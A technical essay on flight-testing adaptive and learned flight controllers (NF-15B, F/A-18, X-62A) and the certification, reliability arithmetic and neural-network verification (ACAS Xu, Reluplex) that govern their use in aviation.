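This is the programme's best evidence that adaptation can help, since the benefit grew as the failure became more severe. But when the pilot repeated one of the test manoeuvres with a multiplier of −1.5, the weights kept changing and raised the gain further. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely but lost stability margin at high frequencies, where too much gain can shake the structure. The algorithm did not measure this margin and would have responded only once oscillations began. Bosworth did not yet have pilot ratings for these later failures.

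### The floating limiter and the flight envelope

The networks ran on a single research computer with no backup. The engineers worried most about a hardover, a faulty command that jumps to an extreme value and stays there. The aircraft already had a monitor that returned control to the conventional system if quantities such as acceleration exceeded set limits. Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated a hardover in pitch and found that the monitor reacted too slowly, as they report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never tripped.

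NASA therefore added a "floating limiter", which put a window around each network's current command. Inside the window the command could change at any rate, and the window moved slowly to stay centred on it. This let the networks make quick small corrections and also build up the large steady command needed to balance a damaged aircraft. If a command reached the edge of the window, the limiter let it change only as fast as the window moved and stopped the learning. If it stayed there for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, control went back to the conventional system. Reaching a fixed outer limit triggered the same switch immediately. In the simulated pitch hardover, the floating limiter kept the peak acceleration to about 2.3 g.

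Ordinary flying did not trigger the limiter, though a few aggressive manoeuvres did. The engineers had set the window's drift rate separately for each type and size of simulated failure, and the settings changed when the failure began. They would not have this information in advance for real battle damage. The limiter therefore protected the experiment well, but it was not ready to serve as a safety system for aircraft in service.

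The tests also covered only a small part of the F-15's flight envelope. The team dropped its plans for supersonic flight because of design difficulties and limited resources. It cleared the controller for flight between 15,000 and 35,000 feet at speeds up to Mach 0.95, and the 2006 handling ratings all came from flights at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The pilots flew only manoeuvres predicted to load the structure to no more than 70 per cent of its design limit. Engaging the networks and a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved each selection.

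### The redesign

Burken and colleagues traced many of the problems to the choice of inputs. The roll and pitch networks each had an input that included the output of the ordinary feedback loop, which depends on the same error that drives the learning. So whenever an error persisted, the weight on this input tended to drift in one direction, as in the earlier one-state example. A delay of four or five computer steps, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, made some error unavoidable whenever the pilot moved the stick. The growing weight raised the gain, which could cause oscillations that produced more error. The large dead zones and the weight limits had been there to contain this cycle.

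The team removed the problematic input in the new version, which allowed smaller dead zones. Learning in roll now began at an error of 2 degrees per second. The team also gave the yaw network a measurement of sideslip, made unused weights decay, and slowed learning during violent manoeuvres. With a normal learning rate G, a single input z and a scaling factor of 1, the slowed rate would be G/(1 + z²), so an input of 3 would cut the rate to a tenth of G.

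With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating for fine tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original networks and 3 with the new ones. In a separate manoeuvre, a roll from one bank angle to another, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second to 7. The redesign improved control under the failure that had exposed the original's faults. However, there were few ratings, and Burken and colleagues say a definitive result would need more.

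Bomben and colleagues had already found that the first version of the controller needed a lot of tuning to work across the flight envelope. They say that needing this much tuning contradicts the promise of robustness to an unforeseen failure.

### Simpler adaptive laws on an F/A-18

In 2009 NASA asked industry, universities and other agencies what it should test next. One suggestion was simpler algorithms that would be easier to verify. NASA tried three on a modified F/A-18, completing ten research flights in 2011. All three added a textbook form of adaptive control to a fixed dynamic-inversion controller. The simplest effectively had one adjustable number each for pitch and roll. Another used the same adjustable numbers but learned more slowly in large manoeuvres and had an extra term to damp its learning. The most complex added one more number per axis to cancel disturbances.

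The most complex control law did best when the simulated damage made the aircraft pitch whenever the pilot rolled. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues report in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* that all three pilots gave it the same ratings for fine tracking as they gave the undamaged aircraft. With a frozen stabilator, adaptation again changed the ratings little. One of the two pilots rated every controller the same, and the other saw a small improvement only with the simplest law. Adaptation did considerably reduce the measured errors in roll, so an engineer who looked only at those errors would have overestimated the benefit to the pilot.

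In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues tested three adaptive control laws under failures that reduced the aircraft's natural damping. All three helped pilots with gross acquisition, but the results for fine tracking were less clear. The team had also required that adaptation "do no harm" to a healthy aircraft, and the most complex law failed this requirement. Its extra adaptive parameter in pitch oscillated during aggressive flying, and the one pilot who tried it on the undamaged aircraft gave its handling qualities in gross acquisition a rating of 5.

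The most serious event was a severe roll oscillation with the law of intermediate complexity. The test aircraft had flown close enough behind the lead aircraft for the vortex from its wingtip to push steadily on one wing. The adaptive law changed its roll setting θ at a rate proportional to the roll error e times the roll rate p:

dθ/dt = Γ·e·p

where Γ is the learning rate. With a constant push, e kept a steady bias, so each roll to one side moved θ in the same direction. At first θ had the right value to cancel the simulated damage. Two rolls about two seconds apart drove it first to zero and then to a similar value with the opposite sign, which doubled the effect of the damage.

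Hanson and colleagues say a filter to remove steady signals would correct this, and they had already used one successfully in pitch. The published ratings for that task come from the pilot's second attempt, so they do not reflect the severe oscillation. The engineers developed the more complex laws because the simplest one had over-adapted and become unstable in early simulations, but in flight it had no significant side effects.

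Miller (2014) concludes in *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* that the much simpler F/A-18 control laws achieved about as much as the NF-15B neural networks. If so, the networks contributed little to the earlier results. Even the simpler laws faced the barriers Miller lists, including the difficulty of verification and engineers' lack of knowledge about how adaptive controllers fail.

### Machine-learned agents on the X-62A

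The next major tests used software agents that learned on the ground, whereas the weights of the NF-15B's neural network had changed during flight. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme called Air Combat Evolution to train the agents for dogfights. They trained largely in simulation, and engineers updated them between flights. The test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that had earlier flown an adaptive controller.

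The agents first flew the aircraft in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the programme had made 21 test flights (DefenseScoop, 2024), and that month an agent flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* page.

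Two pilots stayed aboard the aircraft for safety, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024). The aircraft also had a safety trip system. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said its design let the team revise an agent after one flight and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems.

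The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says the flights proved that aerospace can use non-deterministic AI safely. They did prove that a learned agent can fly a fighter through close combat manoeuvres with two pilots and a trip system ready to intervene. This is an advance on the NF-15B, whose networks only corrected a conventional controller, but it doesn't show that the agent would be safe without those protections.

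### Surprises and rare failures

Flight tests are good at exposing wrong assumptions. The NF-15B simulator predicted many of the aircraft's movements accurately, but the team did not expect the pilots to learn to handle a frozen stabilator as quickly as they did. In 2013 NASA flew the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket on the F/A-18. Miller reports that the six flights uncovered several software bugs, partly because the team followed up anomalies that looked insignificant. The flights also revealed a conflict between the controller and manual steering. When a pilot made rapid corrections because the response was too weak, the algorithm treated them as vibration and lowered the gain, which weakened the response further.

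Such tests reveal much less about failures that are rare or that nobody thought to simulate. NASA's engineers chose the damage in advance, tuned the controllers with similar failures in the simulator, and flew high enough to recover if something went wrong. A fault that appears once in a thousand flights would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the ten F/A-18 flights of 2011. The X-62A flew more often, but its controller changed over the 21 flights. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in that time, or almost 5,000 per flight.

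## What certification standards require, and why learning software did not fit

Civil aviation authorities limit failures that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for any flight-test programme to measure. They therefore judge software by how carefully engineers developed it rather than by a measured failure rate. This works for code that people write from requirements, but it fits badly with both controllers that learn in flight and networks that engineers train beforehand, though for different reasons.

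### From hazard to assurance level

Certification starts from what a function does on the aircraft, regardless of the technology that performs it. Engineers work out what would happen if the function stopped or gave wrong outputs, and put each failure into one of five classes. The class sets the maximum allowed rate of the failure and the assurance level, from A to E, for software that could cause it.

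| Class | Typical effect on an airliner | Maximum rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, crew badly overloaded | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much higher workload, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | about 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | no limit | E |

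The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the record of earlier airliners. They had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them, which gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

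Engineers can reach such a number with hardware by duplicating parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Duplicating a program doesn't help in this way, because both copies contain the same mistake and fail on the same input.

Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178, a standard maintained by RTCA, a private association of aviation organisations. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reports that the FAA also allowed developers to show compliance by other means, but that nobody had defined any, so developers generally treated the standard as mandatory.

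Under DO-178, engineers write down everything the software should do. They link each requirement to the code that implements it, link the code back to the requirements, and test the code against the requirements. Then they measure how much of the code those tests exercised. For example, a line of code might deploy the thrust reversers if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At Level C the tests must execute every statement, so one test with both conditions true is enough. Level B adds a test in which the reversers stay stowed. At Level A the engineer has to show that each condition matters by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. The number of objectives rises from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A.

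If the tests never reach some of the code, either someone forgot a requirement or the code does something no requirement calls for. This check finds almost nothing in a neural network, whose code is a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. A few tests exercise all of it. A network that recognises runways and a network with random weights can run the same code and get the same coverage scores.

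### Three billion hours

Meeting the objectives for Level A does not show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178 attaches no failure rate to its levels. The reason is how long a test would take. Suppose software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt)

To support a rate below 10⁻⁹ at 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that software with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

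e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

That is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A thousand units running day and night would need 340 years. A single failure in that time would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, a change to the software would mean starting again.

The same calculation for separate trials gives the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, then with 95 per cent confidence the failure rate is below about 3/n. SafeOpt's 30 trials on a quadrotor had no violations, so with that confidence its violation rate is below about 10 per cent. The X-62A's 21 flights would support a rate of unsafe flights below about 14 per cent only if the agents had stayed the same throughout.

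Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids the problem. One candidate was the reliability growth model, which follows the failure rate as programmers find and fix faults and extrapolates the trend. Suppose a program begins at one failure in 10,000 hours and each fix halves the rate. It takes 17 fixes to get below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and before the last fix the programmers would wait an average of about 650 million hours for the failure that reveals the fault.

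Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because the teams may misunderstand the same ambiguous requirement or make mistakes on the same hard case. Testing whether the versions fail together that rarely would again take billions of hours.

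In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also published in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of evidence, including growth models, testing, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining them supports stronger claims than any one alone, but still not claims at this level. In a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, software that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t.

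Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise finds that testing cannot establish low enough limits on failure rates for avionics. But a low accident rate doesn't strictly require software that almost never fails, because another part of the system may catch the failure, and engineers can correct a fault after it first appears.

Process evidence cannot establish a rate of 10⁻⁹ either. Regulators accept it because it catches many mistakes and because aircraft software developed this way has a good record. It is weakest when the requirements are wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software was doing what its requirements specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes that killed 346 people. The record also covers only software that people wrote from requirements, so it is little evidence about a network that learned its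 behaviour from data.

### How other industries handle the same arithmetic

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety electronics in plants and machinery. It has four safety integrity levels, and the strictest allows a continuously operating function between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. As in aviation, software mostly reaches a level through prescribed development methods. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest level. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a companion report on AI published in 2024, distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known.

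A supplier can also argue from operating history. At a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the rule of three requires 30 million failure-free hours, which a widely used operating system might well have. The argument fails if the supplier changed the software during that time, if the new plant uses it differently, or if users didn't report every failure.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. ISO/PAS 8800 added guidance on AI in 2024. Road testing can establish more than flight testing because car fleets are so large and human drivers set a lower benchmark for safety. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, about 250 million miles without a death would show that a self-driving system does better than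 that, and 5,000 cars could cover that distance in a year if each drove 50,000 miles.

A reactor's protection system sits idle until it has to shut the reactor down, so engineers measure its reliability per demand. British nuclear regulators have generally been reluctant to accept claims that a single software-based system fails much less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate engineers can test with 30,000 simulated demands. If the plant needs higher reliability, the designer adds a second protection system of a different kind. A report on AI on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, discusses similar questions, including how far a plant can tolerate an AI system's failure and how automated and human supervisors might intervene.

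### Jacklin's six problem areas

Stephen Jacklin, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, reviewed DO-178B, the version then in force, to find where controllers that learn in flight would have difficulty meeting it. He condensed the standard into 25 items and marked six as harder for adaptive systems than for conventional ones. Four were the performance requirements, the detailed software requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. The other two, the plan for certification and the life-cycle records, were harder partly because of the first four. The remaining 19, such as the source code, problem reports and configuration management, posed no special difficulty, although the safety assessment would be more complex.

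Requirements come first because every later step depends on them. For a conventional controller, a designer can require that the loop stay stable if its gain doubles, and can check this at each flight condition. It isn't clear what the equivalent requirement should be for an adaptive controller. On the NF-15B, for instance, the stability margin depended on what the aircraft had just been doing.

Test cases are also difficult to write because engineers want the controller to adapt to damage and upsets that they cannot list in advance. Jacklin points out that a gain schedule would need infinitely many settings to cover these. A requirement to recover from unforeseen damage is hard to turn into a test, because testers can only simulate damage they have already thought of.

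Some software developers disagreed, arguing that adaptive software could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B with the usual methods. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues had earlier accepted a related point from the researcher Santhanam that adaptive software is deterministic, since it always does the same thing if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs.

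The difficulty is that it won't start from the same state. Suppose a controller adjusts one parameter x downhill on the error

E(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x + 1

If the learning algorithm starts at x = 0.05 and takes small steps, it settles at −1.04 with an error of 0.69. If it starts at 0.10, it settles at 0.96 with an error of 1.29. The code is identical and deterministic, but a tiny difference in the starting point produces a different and worse controller. Jacklin and colleagues note that engineers cannot avoid this by always using the same starting point, because the computer may restart in flight or the pilot may switch on the adaptation at any moment. Engineers also need to show that the learning is stable and takes no more than a few seconds, and DO-178B requires the software to behave in service as it did in testing.

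Jacklin and colleagues add that two common fixes, pausing the learning and adding test signals, are ad hoc and very difficult to verify analytically.

Jacklin replied to the developers in 2008 that they could certainly write all the required documents, but DO-178B contained no measure of whether the documents were good enough. The FAA and its designated engineers had to decide, and they had no precedent because the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight controller for civil airspace. A company that wanted to be first would have had to invest in a complete design without knowing what evidence the FAA would accept.

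The developers were right that nothing in the standard forbids adaptation, and according to Jacklin's list, most of the standard applies unchanged. But the six problem areas include the items that establish whether the controller is safe. The obstacle was therefore partly technical and partly a lack of precedent, so better algorithms alone would not remove it.

Jacklin also gives some support to the idea that learning offered too little. Engineers generally considered it good practice to use a conventional controller if one performed acceptably. Jacklin and colleagues say people sometimes proposed learning where gain scheduling would have worked better.

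The FAA does not appear to have since certified a flight controller that learns in service. Its 2024 roadmap mentions no such controller and lists the safety of these systems as a lower-priority research topic. The FAA expects that research to stay at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years.

### Frozen networks and traceability

Freezing the weights removes many of the problems Jacklin identified. The software in service is the same software the engineers tested, and they can start it from the same state every time. Traceability, which Jacklin had marked as no harder for adaptive software, becomes the main difficulty. People can trace an adaptive controller's learning rule to a requirement because they wrote the rule, but a trained network's weights are harder to trace because they come from training.

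According to the FAA, trained networks don't fit the normal design process, in which engineers derive requirements for each system from those for the aircraft, then requirements for each item of software from those for the system, and justify every step. With a trained network, the lowest level of requirements is the network itself, perhaps thousands of weights that nobody can trace to higher-level requirements. Engineers can still show that the computer executes the network correctly, but they can't use the usual links between requirements to show that it is the right network. Analysing how the software might fail is also difficult, because they may be unable to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

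The FAA is working with NASA to explore a possible way around this problem, a set of general aims called the Overarching Properties. Intent means that the engineers have correctly defined what the system should do, and correctness means that it does this under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system that its definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety. Engineers would argue that a system has these properties using whatever evidence suits the technology. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. An engineer can find and delete an unneeded function in ordinary software, but a neural network's unwanted behaviour usually comes from the same weights as its useful behaviour.

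### What regulators now ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has produced the most detailed guidance. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA's early view that assurance should move to the quality of the data and the learning process, an approach EASA called "learning assurance". EASA considered the main challenge to be guaranteeing that a model trained on samples performs adequately on operational data that was not in those samples.

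In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels by the role it leaves to people. Level 0 only gathers and analyses information. Level 1 assists a person, and Level 2 makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. At Level 3, people have little or no chance to intervene in real time. These levels are separate from DO-178's, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. In a loop as fast as the NF-15B's, no pilot could review each step.

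EASA suggests asking applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their data and whether the data represent real operations. It also suggests asking them to state the boundaries of the operating domain (the range of conditions for which the evidence holds) and which uses fall outside the system's purpose. The evidence should cover normal, abnormal and extreme cases within those boundaries.

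The rule of three shows why both the data and the operating domain matter. Suppose a runway detector gets a million test images right, all randomly sampled from real operations. Its error rate is then below about 3 per million images, which at one image per second still allows an error about every 93 hours. A well-designed system can ignore one odd image, but successive images look alike, so the errors may come in long runs. If the test images all came from dry European airports in daylight, the calculation does not apply to snow, dust or darkness.

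After approval, EASA expects operators to watch for declining performance, misuse, and drift in the system's input data. The FAA would monitor a frozen network through the existing safety programme for aircraft in service. A company may train a better version on operating data, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. To update a model between flights, as the X-62A team did, a civil manufacturer would need a much quicker form of assurance than now exists.

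The FAA doesn't expect to need new regulations for frozen networks. Its current rules already require any system to perform its intended function and limit the effects of its failures, but there is no accepted way to show that a frozen network does so. The agency plans to begin with less critical uses and agree on the criteria for each project separately. For small drones, it might accept Level D for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. In its roadmap, the agency estimated that US and other authorities might have agreed methods for highly critical frozen networks within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

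### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says they respond to the EU's AI Act. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal is to apply those standards to particular areas such as airworthiness and air traffic control. EASA planned to publish it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists more than a dozen EU regulations that may need amendment. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, by 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal or published the second.

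Industry is writing its own standard, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, set up in 2019. The committee first produced a gap analysis of why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI, published as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot on the new standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

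| Document | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Level 1 and 2 machine learning | Guidance since March 2024 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | General rules for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026, replies pending in September |
| EASA's second proposal | Rules for each area of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 |
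| FAA roadmap | Plans and principles | Published in 2024, no date for formal guidance |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Frozen networks from supervised learning, up to Level C | Draft |

The FAA's roadmap scheduled two draft policies for late 2024 and papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, though the agency may already have issued the two it had planned. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) found that it was still uncertain how to certify such systems and recommended new standards specific to AI. The report, held in the US transport department's library, covers research that ended in 2024.

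### What the drafts leave out

ARP6983 deals only with supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known answers and then freeze it. It would cover a network that copies a slow but trusted controller, but the committee has left reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, to a second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of that gap in June 2027. EASA's first proposal also covers unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known answers, but it leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The draft third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June, addresses reinforcement learning as guidance rather than as a rule.

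The Level C limit matters even more for flight control, because if a network's failure could by itself destroy the aircraft, its software would have to meet Level A, and developers could not use ARP6983 even after publication. The committee describes the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also falls roughly where testing becomes practical. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the rule of three requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units could complete in about four months.

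Designers can still use a Level C network in a more critical function. Aviation's standard for system development allows a less rigorously developed component in a function whose failure would be catastrophic, as long as an independent Level A component shares the function and can prevent the catastrophe. One way to do this is run-time assurance, in which a verified monitor switches control to a verified backup.

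None of the drafts provides a way to certify a network that keeps learning in flight. SAE International and EUROCAE explicitly exclude such networks. The FAA thinks it might need new regulations for them, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification, because nobody can approve every version in advance.

Certification may not be the only obstacle to learned flight controllers, because manufacturers mostly raise other applications of machine learning with regulators. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility and the prediction of optimal flight paths as examples of what aviation wants from machine learning. The FAA's examples are image recognition, perception of the surroundings and quick approximate solutions to difficult equations. These examples suggest that companies see more value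 in learning where conventional engineering struggles than in loops that a fixed controller already handles well, although some may not ask for an approval they don't expect to get.

Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, told an FAA meeting that the lack of an accepted method also makes development uneconomically expensive and delays adoption in safety-critical systems. A company may therefore find a learned controller too expensive mainly because there is no accepted way to certify it.

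## Checking trained networks and surrounding them with verified fallbacks

Engineers have two main ways to argue that a frozen network is safe without tracing every weight to a requirement. They can use a solver to prove that the network's outputs meet stated conditions for every input in a given range, or they can leave the network unproved and add simpler, verified components that take over before it causes harm. Researchers developed much of the first approach on a single aviation system, ACAS Xu.

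### From lookup tables to small networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Every second it advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The advice depends on the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers computed scores for these five options in advance and stored them in a table.

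*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers reduced it to 120 million states, but it still needed more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. Certifying newer hardware would have been slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version below about 120 MB. They trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the table's scores.

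The best and second-best options often have similar scores, so small errors in the network's scores can change the advice. When trained with an ordinary error measure, the network reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the ranking raised this to 90 to 94 per cent. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed out jumps between the table's grid points.

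### How a solver splits on a ReLU

A later version used 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together they took up less than 3 MB. Each had five inputs, five outputs and 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs) in six layers. A ReLU is "active" when it passes a positive number on unchanged and "inactive" when it turns a negative number into zero.

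Once the set of active units is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input breaks a given rule. But 300 units can each be active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that avoids checking most of them.

A network with two units shows how splitting works. Let the input x lie between −1 and 2, and let

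a = ReLU(x),  b = ReLU(x − 1),  y = a − b

The solver has to prove that the output y never exceeds 1, so it searches for an x that makes y larger.

1. It first bounds each unit separately. Since a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, y might be as high as 2, which settles nothing.
2. It then splits on b and assumes that b is inactive. In that case x is at most 1, so a is at most 1 and y is at most 1.
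3. Next it assumes that b is active. Now x is at least 1, so a must be active too, and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, which proves the rule for every x in the range. One split was enough because the bound on a was already low enough with b inactive, and a had to be active when b was active. If the rule had been that y never exceeds 0.8, the inactive case would have contained a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

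Reluplex also delays splitting. It temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistency, and splits on that unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units often settled the rest. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

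| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" in one of the situations with an intruder directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
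| The advice is "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The 35 networks that violated the second property tended to repeat their previous advice. The researchers decided this was acceptable, in effect rejecting the property. The counterexample to the last property revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, so they planned to retrain the network.

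Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct proofs.

### What current solvers can handle

Solvers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 checks in the ACAS Xu benchmark within the limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. A two-person team built one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it came second overall.

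The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. It settled 63 per cent of the hardest set, which contained 60 checks on image classifiers. The organisers had deliberately included checks that the same solver couldn't finish in 1,000 seconds, so this figure doesn't represent typical networks. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but the checks on it covered only small changes to particular images.

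Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug, and even the winner did so once. An engineer who relies on a tool's proof therefore also has to trust the tool. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proving that aircraft don't collide

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single output of a single network. A proof that the network always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead doesn't show that the aircraft will miss the intruder. Advisories that alternated between left and right every second would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would still fly almost straight at the intruder. A proof of safety has to cover the aircraft's motion and the whole sequence of advisories.

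In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from every possible collision, defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. At each step they calculated where the two aircraft could have been a second earlier and ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. They stopped when no earlier state was possible or when they reached the start of an encounter, with the aircraft about ten nautical miles apart. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the two aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid and calculated the networks' inputs from the rounded values.

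The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and aircraft also collided when using the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe in narrower conditions. One proof covered speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft, a small part of the permitted range of 100 to 1,200. It involved 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Another took about a minute and covered a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. At 964 feet per second, aircraft using the original networks could still collide.

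Random testing would probably have missed that last case, in which vertical separation was changing. Only about seven of 150 million simulated encounters of this kind ended in a collision, and in none of those seven was the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. The networks were early prototypes, though, and Bak and Tran did not analyze the original table in the same way, so their results don't show how many of the collisions came from compressing it.

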